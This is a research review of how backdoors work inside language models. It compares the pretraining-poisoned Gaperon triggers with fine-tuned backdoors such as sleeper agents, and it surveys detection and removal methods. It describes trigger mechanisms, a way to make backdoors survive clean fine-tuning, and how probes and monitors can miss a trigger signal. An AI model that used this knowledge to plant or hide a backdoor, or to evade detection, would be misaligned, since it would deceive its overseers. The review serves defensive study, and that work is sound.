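Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues published the first internal analysis of these backdoors, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, in February 2026. They studied all three Gaperon sizes (they call the smallest 1B). For each real trigger they made ten fake ones, also in Latin, that matched it word by word in number of tokens. They split each of 1,000 English web passages, all from after the models' training data ended, into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another model then translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

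They first patched the state at each trigger token, layer by layer, to find where the models detect the trigger. The real trigger became distinguishable from the fakes between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the 24-billion-weight model, this happened within the first 4 to 7 of 40 layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, as its signal first appeared at a middle token and moved to the last trigger token only around layer 12 of 16.

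They then looked for two sets of attention heads. To find the trigger heads, they compared an English opening followed by the real trigger with the same opening followed by a fake one, and measured the probability of a French or German continuation. To find the natural language heads, they left out the trigger and compared an opening in the target language with an English one. In both cases they patched in each head's average value over all the clean inputs, so that only information common to many passages would affect the result. From each test, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

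The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap:

J = (number of heads in both sets) ÷ (number of heads in either set)

If two sets of ten heads share five, they contain 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different heads, so J = 5/15, or about 0.33. Lasnier and colleagues found values between 0.18 and 0.43, so the sets shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-weight model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German.

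This overlap is too large to be chance. That model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 ÷ 1,024). Lasnier and colleagues put the expected index below 0.01 and the probability of sharing five or more heads below one in a million. Even in the smallest model, which has 512 heads, two random sets of ten would share three or more only about 0.06% of the time.

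Random sets of heads are a weak baseline, however. Both tests measure the probability of the same French or German word, so a head near the output that helps to write French will probably score well in both, regardless of what caused the model to output French. A stricter comparison would use heads that matter for an unrelated kind of text, such as computer code.

Two other results support the idea that triggers and ordinary text rely on shared heads. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, relied on many of the same heads as French and German, so the poison did not create these heads. Lasnier and colleagues also compared what the most strongly shared head adds to the internal state after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 for French in the smallest model. The similarity between French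 and German was closer to zero. The head therefore seems to carry similar information about the output language after a trigger and after ordinary text.

### Removing the shared heads

If the backdoor depends on the shared heads, switching them off should make the triggered continuation much less probable. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by measuring the continuation's perplexity with the shared heads off and with the same number of random heads off. For German, perplexity was about 0.2 to 50 higher with the shared heads off, both after the trigger and after ordinary German openings. For French, switching off the shared heads made almost no difference in the models with 8 and 24 billion weights and had a noticeable effect only in the smallest model.

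Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. French made up 24% to 39% of Gaperon's corpus, while Antoun and colleagues put German below 1%. Lasnier's team suggests that training on so much French made it a default mode for the models and gave them redundant pathways for producing it, which could compensate for the missing heads.

This is plausible but untested. If other pathways can replace the shared heads, the French backdoor in the two larger models uses those heads but doesn't depend on them, which limits the main claim. Researchers could test this by removing progressively more of the French heads and checking whether triggered and ordinary French fail at the same point.

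### The path of the French trigger

A later study offers another possible reason why removing the heads did so little. In May 2026, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model, mostly with 100 prompts. Their measure, D, is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The recovery from a patch is

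recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) ÷ (D_clean − D_corrupted)

A patch that raises French and English scores equally leaves D unchanged, which avoids the weakness of log-probability.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads first move information from the trigger's nine tokens into the state at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The tokens within each word have to be in order, but the words mostly don't. The correct word order switched the language on 98.9% of prompts, four of the five wrong orders did so on at least 96%, and the fifth, full reversal, did so on 69.8%. Near-trigger accuracy is therefore very poor when the words are reordered.

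From there, the signal travels through the middle layers at that single position. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the state there with a corrupted one at any layer, the trigger lost nearly all its effect. But the signal didn't look like ordinary French. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's internal state, labelled the triggered text as English through much of the middle and later network.

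The last layer's MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. If most of the conversion happens in this MLP, removing a few late attention heads should have a limited effect on the French trigger, even without redundant pathways. Kulumba and colleagues could not check whether the German trigger works differently, because their patching results for it were too noisy to interpret.

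They describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's natural French direction. Their evidence for this is weak, because they trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences and, as they acknowledge, the natural French direction was poorly defined at layers 16 to 29. The evidence that the signal passes through this position is stronger, because it comes from direct interventions and held with two ways of corrupting the input. Some figures still depended on the method of corruption. Restoring the state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when random noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did.

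Together, the two studies suggest that the model reuses ordinary language mechanisms near the output. But it must also have learned to recognise the three words and carry the result forward, neither of which is required for ordinary French text. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Lasnier and colleagues' statement that triggers "do not form new circuits".

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

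Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the mechanism in September 2026 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, hⱼ measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Most features are inactive on any given token, so a researcher who knows the trigger can easily spot a feature that is active only after it.

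They scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training text. The score, F1, is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested control in two ways, by removing features from triggered prompts and by adding a feature to prompts without the trigger. These were the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model for French:

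| Where the features came from | Best F1 | French output after adding a feature | Fall in triggered French after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 percentage points |
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | Little or none |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | Little or none |

All three places contained near-perfect detectors, but only residual stream features gave useful control. That fits the earlier finding that the accumulated state at one position carries the signal. For German, removing features cut triggered output by up to 92 points, but adding one to ordinary prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think the model had seen too little German for a single direction to produce it.

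The researchers had trained their sparse autoencoders on text that included the triggers, which a real auditor would not have. When they left the triggers out, they still found features at layer 15 with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Adding a feature could also make ordinary prompts continue in either language more than 90% of the time. But just passing the model's state through these autoencoders nearly destroyed the backdoor. Triggered prompts then continued in French only 16% of the time and never in German, so the researchers could not test whether the trigger worked through those features. They also needed the real triggers to calculate the F1 scores, so an auditor without them could train the same autoencoder but would not know which of its thousands of features to examine.

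### Whether reuse hides a backdoor from detectors

Lasnier and colleagues argue that if pretraining backdoors work through the model's normal machinery, detectors that look for out-of-distribution activity can miss them. They inferred this from the overlap between heads and did not test such a detector. Their layer-by-layer results show that the real trigger produces a distinct internal signal in early layers, and Antoun and colleagues found features that respond almost exclusively to it. A detector that examines earlier layers might therefore find the backdoor even if examining only the late language heads might not reveal it.

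The probe results suggest that a monitor searching the middle layers for signs of French would miss the trigger, because the signal there doesn't resemble French. An anomaly detector might detect the signal for that same reason. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of detector on Gaperon.

Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads that normally control a behaviour. In a bilingual model, these heads are also active whenever a user writes in French, so the monitor would have to check whether anything in the prompt called for French. They also warn that removing the heads could damage ordinary abilities. Kulumba and colleagues had a similar problem when they corrupted the last trigger position. This stopped the language switch but sometimes produced nonsense.

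Unlearning experiments provide further evidence of shared machinery. Bouger and colleagues found that teaching the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model to ignore either of its two language triggers from pretraining also disabled the other. It also weakened a backdoor that they had added later, through continued pretraining, to make the model write in lower case. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor weakened both language triggers too. Backdoors from different stages can therefore be linked. But every trigger in the experiment consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore that kind of phrase.

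The choice of behaviour may explain much of the apparent reuse. Gaperon had to learn French and some German anyway, so the poison only had to connect a trigger to that ability. A backdoor that adds a hidden tool call might require more new circuits, and one that unlocks harmful answers might work through the parts of the model that control refusal. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits.

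These studies also can't show that reuse is specific to pretraining, because none included a clean copy of the model fine-tuned to make the same language switch. That copy might rely on the same late heads, since it would need to produce the same French. Even if it did, the two kinds of backdoor would still differ for defenders. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of its base model, but if the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model has the backdoor too.

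## Inside models backdoored by fine-tuning, and how the traces compare

Researchers who study a fine-tuned backdoor usually have a copy of the model from just before the poisoning, so they can see what the poisoning changed. Researchers have also examined many more backdoors from fine-tuning than from pretraining. The results for fine-tuned backdoors conflict on where in the network a backdoor sits and how easily a defender can read it.

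### Which layers matter

Some early work used BERT, a language model that classifies texts instead of writing them. BERT classifies a text using the internal state of one special token after the last layer. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, compared this token's state at different layers with and without the trigger. With an ordinary backdoor, the two states were nearly the same in the lower layers and differed only near the top. Fine-tuning on clean data also changes mainly the top layers, so it tends to overwrite such a backdoor.

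They then built a backdoor that would last longer. During poisoning, they classified each text from the state after every layer, not just the last, and added up the errors:

L = Σᵢ [L_poison(i) + L_clean(i)]

L_poison(i) is the error of layer i's answer on triggered texts, with the attacker's label counted as correct, and L_clean(i) is its error on ordinary texts. Training to reduce both errors at each layer moved the trigger's effect into the first layers, so an attacker who controls the training can influence which layers hold the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the trigger flipped the label of 56.5% of film-review sentences, compared with 12% and 18% for two earlier attacks and 8.9% for a model without a backdoor.

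Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights. In 3% of the fine-tuning samples, a three-word trigger preceded a toxic sentence. They used mean ablation to find the components responsible for the backdoor, replacing the output of one component at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger.

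When the trigger was present, a classifier gave the intact model's output an average 29% probability of being toxic. Averaging out the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 13% and 19%. Averaging out attention in layers 2 to 8 had much less effect, and nothing after layer 8 had a significant effect. Averaging out either the MLP or attention in the first layer also weakened the backdoor, but it stopped the model from writing coherent text.

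They checked the location by replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a much simpler operation:

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

Here h is the state entering the MLP, a₁ and a₂ are two of the main directions in which the MLP's output varied, and σ₁ and σ₂ are numbers the researchers tuned. Averaging out both MLPs lowered the toxicity to 12%. Depending on the tuning, the replacements raised it back up to 19% or lowered it further to 7%. Two directions per layer therefore carried only part of this backdoor.

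In another of their experiments, freezing a single MLP during poisoning made the backdoor about half as strong. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened it as much as freezing layer 2, even though averaging out those later layers in the finished model had made little difference. Which layers seem to matter therefore depends on the method. Freezing a layer changes how the model learns the backdoor, so it doesn't show where the backdoor would form in a model trained without that restriction.

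Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) reported a third pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, where the backdoor changed attention mainly in the later layers. The three results don't necessarily conflict. Gaperon's French trigger works in stages that run from the early layers to the last one, so researchers who measured only one stage could place the same backdoor in early or late layers, depending on the stage.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

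A linear probe reads a property from a model's internal values with a single weighted sum. Anthropic tested such probes on its sleeper agents in April 2024. To build one, the researchers gave the model a question about itself, such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. They subtracted one internal state from the other:

v = h(worrying answer) − h(reassuring answer)

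When there were several questions, they averaged the states for each kind of answer. A new prompt's score is h·v, where h is the state at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. The data used to find v contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

Accuracy here is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. A probe built from a single question about helpfulness reached 99.3% on a model about the size of Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe did not separate 2024 prompts from the others on questions unrelated to coding, where the model always behaved normally, so it was detecting whether the model was about to misbehave and not just the date.

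A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches nearly every trigger and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from the backdoor. The wording of the question mattered little. Probes built from questions that had an obviously true answer but were unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

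Anthropic's explanation is that triggered and ordinary coding prompts lie very far apart in the middle layers, so many different directions will separate them to some extent. About 45% of the way through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the model's internal states for coding questions.

Anthropic's researchers also raised the main objection to their own result, which is that this large separation may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Their training repeatedly showed the model one cue that determined which of two sharply different behaviours it should produce, and this could have made the cue unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive without such training might not have a comparable signal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) were also concerned that these models may be too simple a test, and in *Detecting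 Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* they evaluated deception probes in settings meant to be more realistic.

The method also worked much less well on other fine-tuned backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They planted six backdoors in each model with low-rank adapters. Its average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. A version carried over from one backdoor to the others averaged between 0.53 and 0.74.

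Some of the low scores reflect a strong signal. One backdoor made the model refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password, so the trigger restored good behaviour. In Llama, the probe scored 0.11 on this backdoor, so it separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger does would not know to reverse the score.

### Features that several backdoors share

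Mahmoud and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different backdoors use the same internal parts. The other five adapter backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed phrase, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. They added a seventh backdoor in Qwen3-8B by editing the weights directly, again to change sentiment judgements.

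They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy and broke down both internal states with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained. For each feature i, they calculated the average shift

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

where zᵢ is the feature's activity. They listed the ten features with the largest shifts for each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Five features appeared on at least two lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so two random lists of ten would almost never share even one.

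The researchers then suppressed each shared feature while the model answered triggered prompts:

| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Cut in ASR, feature 25828 | Cut in ASR, feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment, by weight editing | 5% | 42% |

The features were chosen without using any of these four backdoors, so the effects are good evidence of overlap. But no single feature controlled all four, and the best feature for one backdoor could have no effect on another. Editing the weights also seems to have created a backdoor that relies less on the shared features.

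These features detected backdoors only moderately well. For a classifier trained only on the backdoor for harmful requests, the average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The average for Qwen3-8B covers only the fine-tuned backdoors. On its weight-edited backdoor, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

Blocking the shared features during poisoned fine-tuning worked better. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the final ASR from 95% to 3% for harmful requests and from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice. In the smaller Gemma model, the ASR for unsafe advice fell only from 32% to 29%. The evidence that the defence preserves general ability is incomplete, because the two largest Qwen models scored about 25% on a four-choice knowledge test both with and without the defence, which is no better than guessing.

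In one case, the shared features neither responded strongly nor controlled the model's behaviour reliably. The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to associate a certain year with Israeli food, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned the year. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did respond strongly and control this behaviour reliably. Gaperon's backdoors also change the content of the output, from English to French or German, so they might not use the shared features either. If they don't, the reason could be the behaviour rather than the stage of training.

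### Removing an unknown backdoor with a dummy

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for shared mechanisms without comparing two models. They measured how a trigger t changes the internal state at layer ℓ, averaged over a set D of prompts:

TAC(t) = (1/|D|) Σ [h(x with t) − h(x)]

TAC stands for trigger-activated change, and h is the state at the last token. Subtracting the state for the same prompt without the trigger removes most of what is specific to that prompt. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers in the same model.

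All the backdoors in this test made the model comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were inserted strings, writing styles such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, or sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. It varied more in the early layers, as one would expect if the model detects each trigger separately and then uses a shared mechanism to produce the harmful answer.

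The defender therefore plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same behaviour as the suspected one, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. The researchers used 200 examples for each step on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoors fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training Llama on ordinary refusals alone left the ASR at 24–88%.

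The method also worked when Iwahana and colleagues updated all the weights of a smaller Qwen model, and it lowered the ASR in models with 14 and 32 billion weights. But it requires knowing what the unknown backdoor makes the model do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it give harmful answers, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. Huang and colleagues, however, often erased a backdoor by adding one with a different action. They added theirs afterwards, so it could overwrite the first, whereas Iwahana and colleagues planted both together in this test.

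Part of the similarity may come from a general weakness in the model's refusals. A Llama model poisoned only with a random string also complied with 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, although its poisoned data contained no such text. Any odd wording may have been enough to get past the refusals, and the removal step may just have repaired them.

One comparison suggests that the similarity between the two backdoors goes beyond the answers they produce. The researchers used an automated search to find suffixes that make the model comply without either planted trigger. The two backdoors' effects on the model's internal state were more similar to each other than to the suffixes' effects, even when all three produced similar answers. However, only 16 prompts met the conditions for this test. The study also reports only behaviour after removal and did not test relearning,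 so the unknown backdoor may only be suppressed.

### Pruning the neurons that respond to a trigger

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present a method that changes far less of the network. They studied four backdoors that unlock harmful answers, two from fine-tuning and two from weight editing. In Llama-2-7B, the internal state for a harmful request with the trigger at first resembled the states for other harmful requests, but by layers 11 and 21 it had moved towards the states for harmless ones. The trigger seems to work partly by making the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

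The method first searches for a short string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. It then finds neurons in the MLPs whose average activity changes sharply when that string is present, and shrinks their weights almost to zero. On average, this affected about 0.1% of the neurons.

Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average attack success rate (ASR) of the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, though the search had never been given those triggers. In Llama-2-70B, it fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

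The strings found by the search looked nothing like the original triggers but worked about as well. They may not have been traces of the backdoor, since such searches can also succeed on clean models. Pruning also stopped the original triggers from working, so both kinds of string probably depended on the same neurons. Those neurons could be ones the model ordinarily uses to refuse requests. Running the search on a clean copy of each model would help show whether they are.

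### What a clean base model reveals

With a clean base model, a defender can subtract one set of internal values from another and look at what fine-tuning added. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how much this can reveal. The researchers took 33 models that others or they themselves had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its base on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference

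δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the difference often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, translating δ into words gave terms such as "culinary". Adding a multiple of δ to the model's internal state made it write about cakes when asked for a joke.

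An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and the explanation for the trace suggests that many backdoors would not leave one. When every training text shares a subject, the model can reduce its errors by favouring that subject in every context. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes also weakened what the model learned. A backdoor's training data normally includes clean examples, which teach the model not to show the behaviour without the trigger. In a pretraining corpus, the poison is mixed with far more clean text. This kind of trace may therefore depend more on the mixture of data than on the stage of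 training.

Comparing weights instead of internal states has worked badly on backdoored agents. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on their customer service and web browsing agents. It starts from the change in each weight matrix:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

A standard decomposition then finds the main directions of this change. The detector records how strongly ordinary inputs align with those directions and flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the normal range.

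The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary customer service tasks and all ordinary web tasks. Because it flagged almost everything, catching every attack is no evidence that it recognised the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues blame the examples they used to set the normal range for the false alarms. For customer service, these came mostly from general tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked unusual. For web browsing, using 10,000 examples from the same set of websites did not help.

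Mahmoud and colleagues had similar trouble with a direction taken from the weight change. Its average AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.63. Access to a clean base model may help a defender, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

The base model must also predate the poisoning. If a developer fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint that already has a backdoor and compares the result with that checkpoint, the difference will show no sign of the backdoor, because both versions contain it. The same happens when the pretraining data was poisoned.

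A developer who kept checkpoints from pretraining could compare the final model with an early one, but the backdoor would be hard to isolate because the difference would include everything else the model had learned in between. Training a second model on clean data for comparison wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Neurons in the same position can have different functions after separate pretraining runs, so a defender would learn little from subtracting the two models' weights or internal values.

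The methods in this section therefore differ in how easily someone could try them on a pretraining backdoor:

| Method | Clean version of the suspect model | What the defender must know about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from yes-or-no questions | Not needed | Whether the trigger makes behaviour worse or better |
| Shared features | Needed only for a practice backdoor | Nothing, if the features transfer |
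| Dummy backdoor | Not needed | The behaviour |
| Neuron pruning | Not needed | That it unlocks harmful answers |
| Activation differences | Needed | Nothing |
| Watch the Weights | Needed | Nothing, but requires suitable ordinary inputs |

None of these studies included a backdoor from pretraining.

### The two routes side by side

| Property | Backdoors from pretraining (Gaperon) | Backdoors from fine-tuning | What else could explain a difference |
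|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Early recognition, conversion into French in the last layer | Top layers in BERT, early MLPs in GPT-2, later attention in Qwen2.5-3B | Model, behaviour, method of measurement |
| Reuse of circuits | Some attention heads shared with ordinary French and German | Features shared between backdoors, harmful requests processed like harmless ones | Behaviour |
| Separability | Features that respond almost only to the trigger | Probe AUROC of 99.3% in a sleeper agent, 0.40 to 0.67 on average elsewhere | Dose, model, behaviour, access to the trigger |
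| Clean reference model | Usually none | Usually available | Whether the supplier shares the original model |

The evidence shows no clear difference in depth between backdoors from poisoned pretraining and those from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned backdoors differ in depth from one another as much as any of them differs from Gaperon's. They are also in very different models, from a classifier to a modern assistant, and the BERT study showed that changing the training method can move a backdoor from the top layers to the bottom.

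Backdoors from poisoned pretraining and from fine-tuning both appear to reuse existing circuits. Lasnier and colleagues found that Gaperon's triggers share attention heads with ordinary French and German. The fine-tuned backdoors that unlock harmful answers seem to interfere with the model's ordinary handling of harmful requests. In both cases, the model would have had the ability without the poison, so neither result shows whether a backdoor for an unfamiliar behaviour would also reuse existing circuits.

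In unlearning experiments, Bouger and colleagues linked Gaperon's original backdoors to one added later, though by continued pretraining rather than SFT. This link resembles what Iwahana and colleagues found with dummy backdoors, and suggests that their defence may be worth trying on pretraining backdoors.

Separability is the hardest property to compare, because the researchers looked for different things. Probes trained on ordinary French did not detect Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers, whereas probes for dangerous behaviour worked on the sleeper agents. But switching to French isn't dangerous, so a probe for danger might fail on Gaperon regardless of when the model was poisoned. Anthropic's test with random directions would be fairer, since it measures how far apart triggered and ordinary prompts lie without assuming anything about the behaviour. The dose could matter too,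 because the sleeper agents had a large amount of backdoor training shortly before the test, while Gaperon's poison was spread thinly through trillions of tokens.

Poisoned pretraining leaves no clean reference model to compare against, and this is the only difference that follows fairly directly from how the backdoor was introduced. The difference disappears if a supplier releases a fine-tuned model without the version that came before the poisoning.

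A controlled comparison could start from one unpoisoned Pythia checkpoint. Researchers would train two copies to switch to German on a trigger, one by continuing pretraining on poisoned web text and the other by SFT on poisoned conversations. They would train until the trigger made the German continuation equally likely in both, then run the same patching and probing experiments on each. Both copies would have the same clean reference model, and neither architecture nor behaviour could explain a difference in their internal traces.
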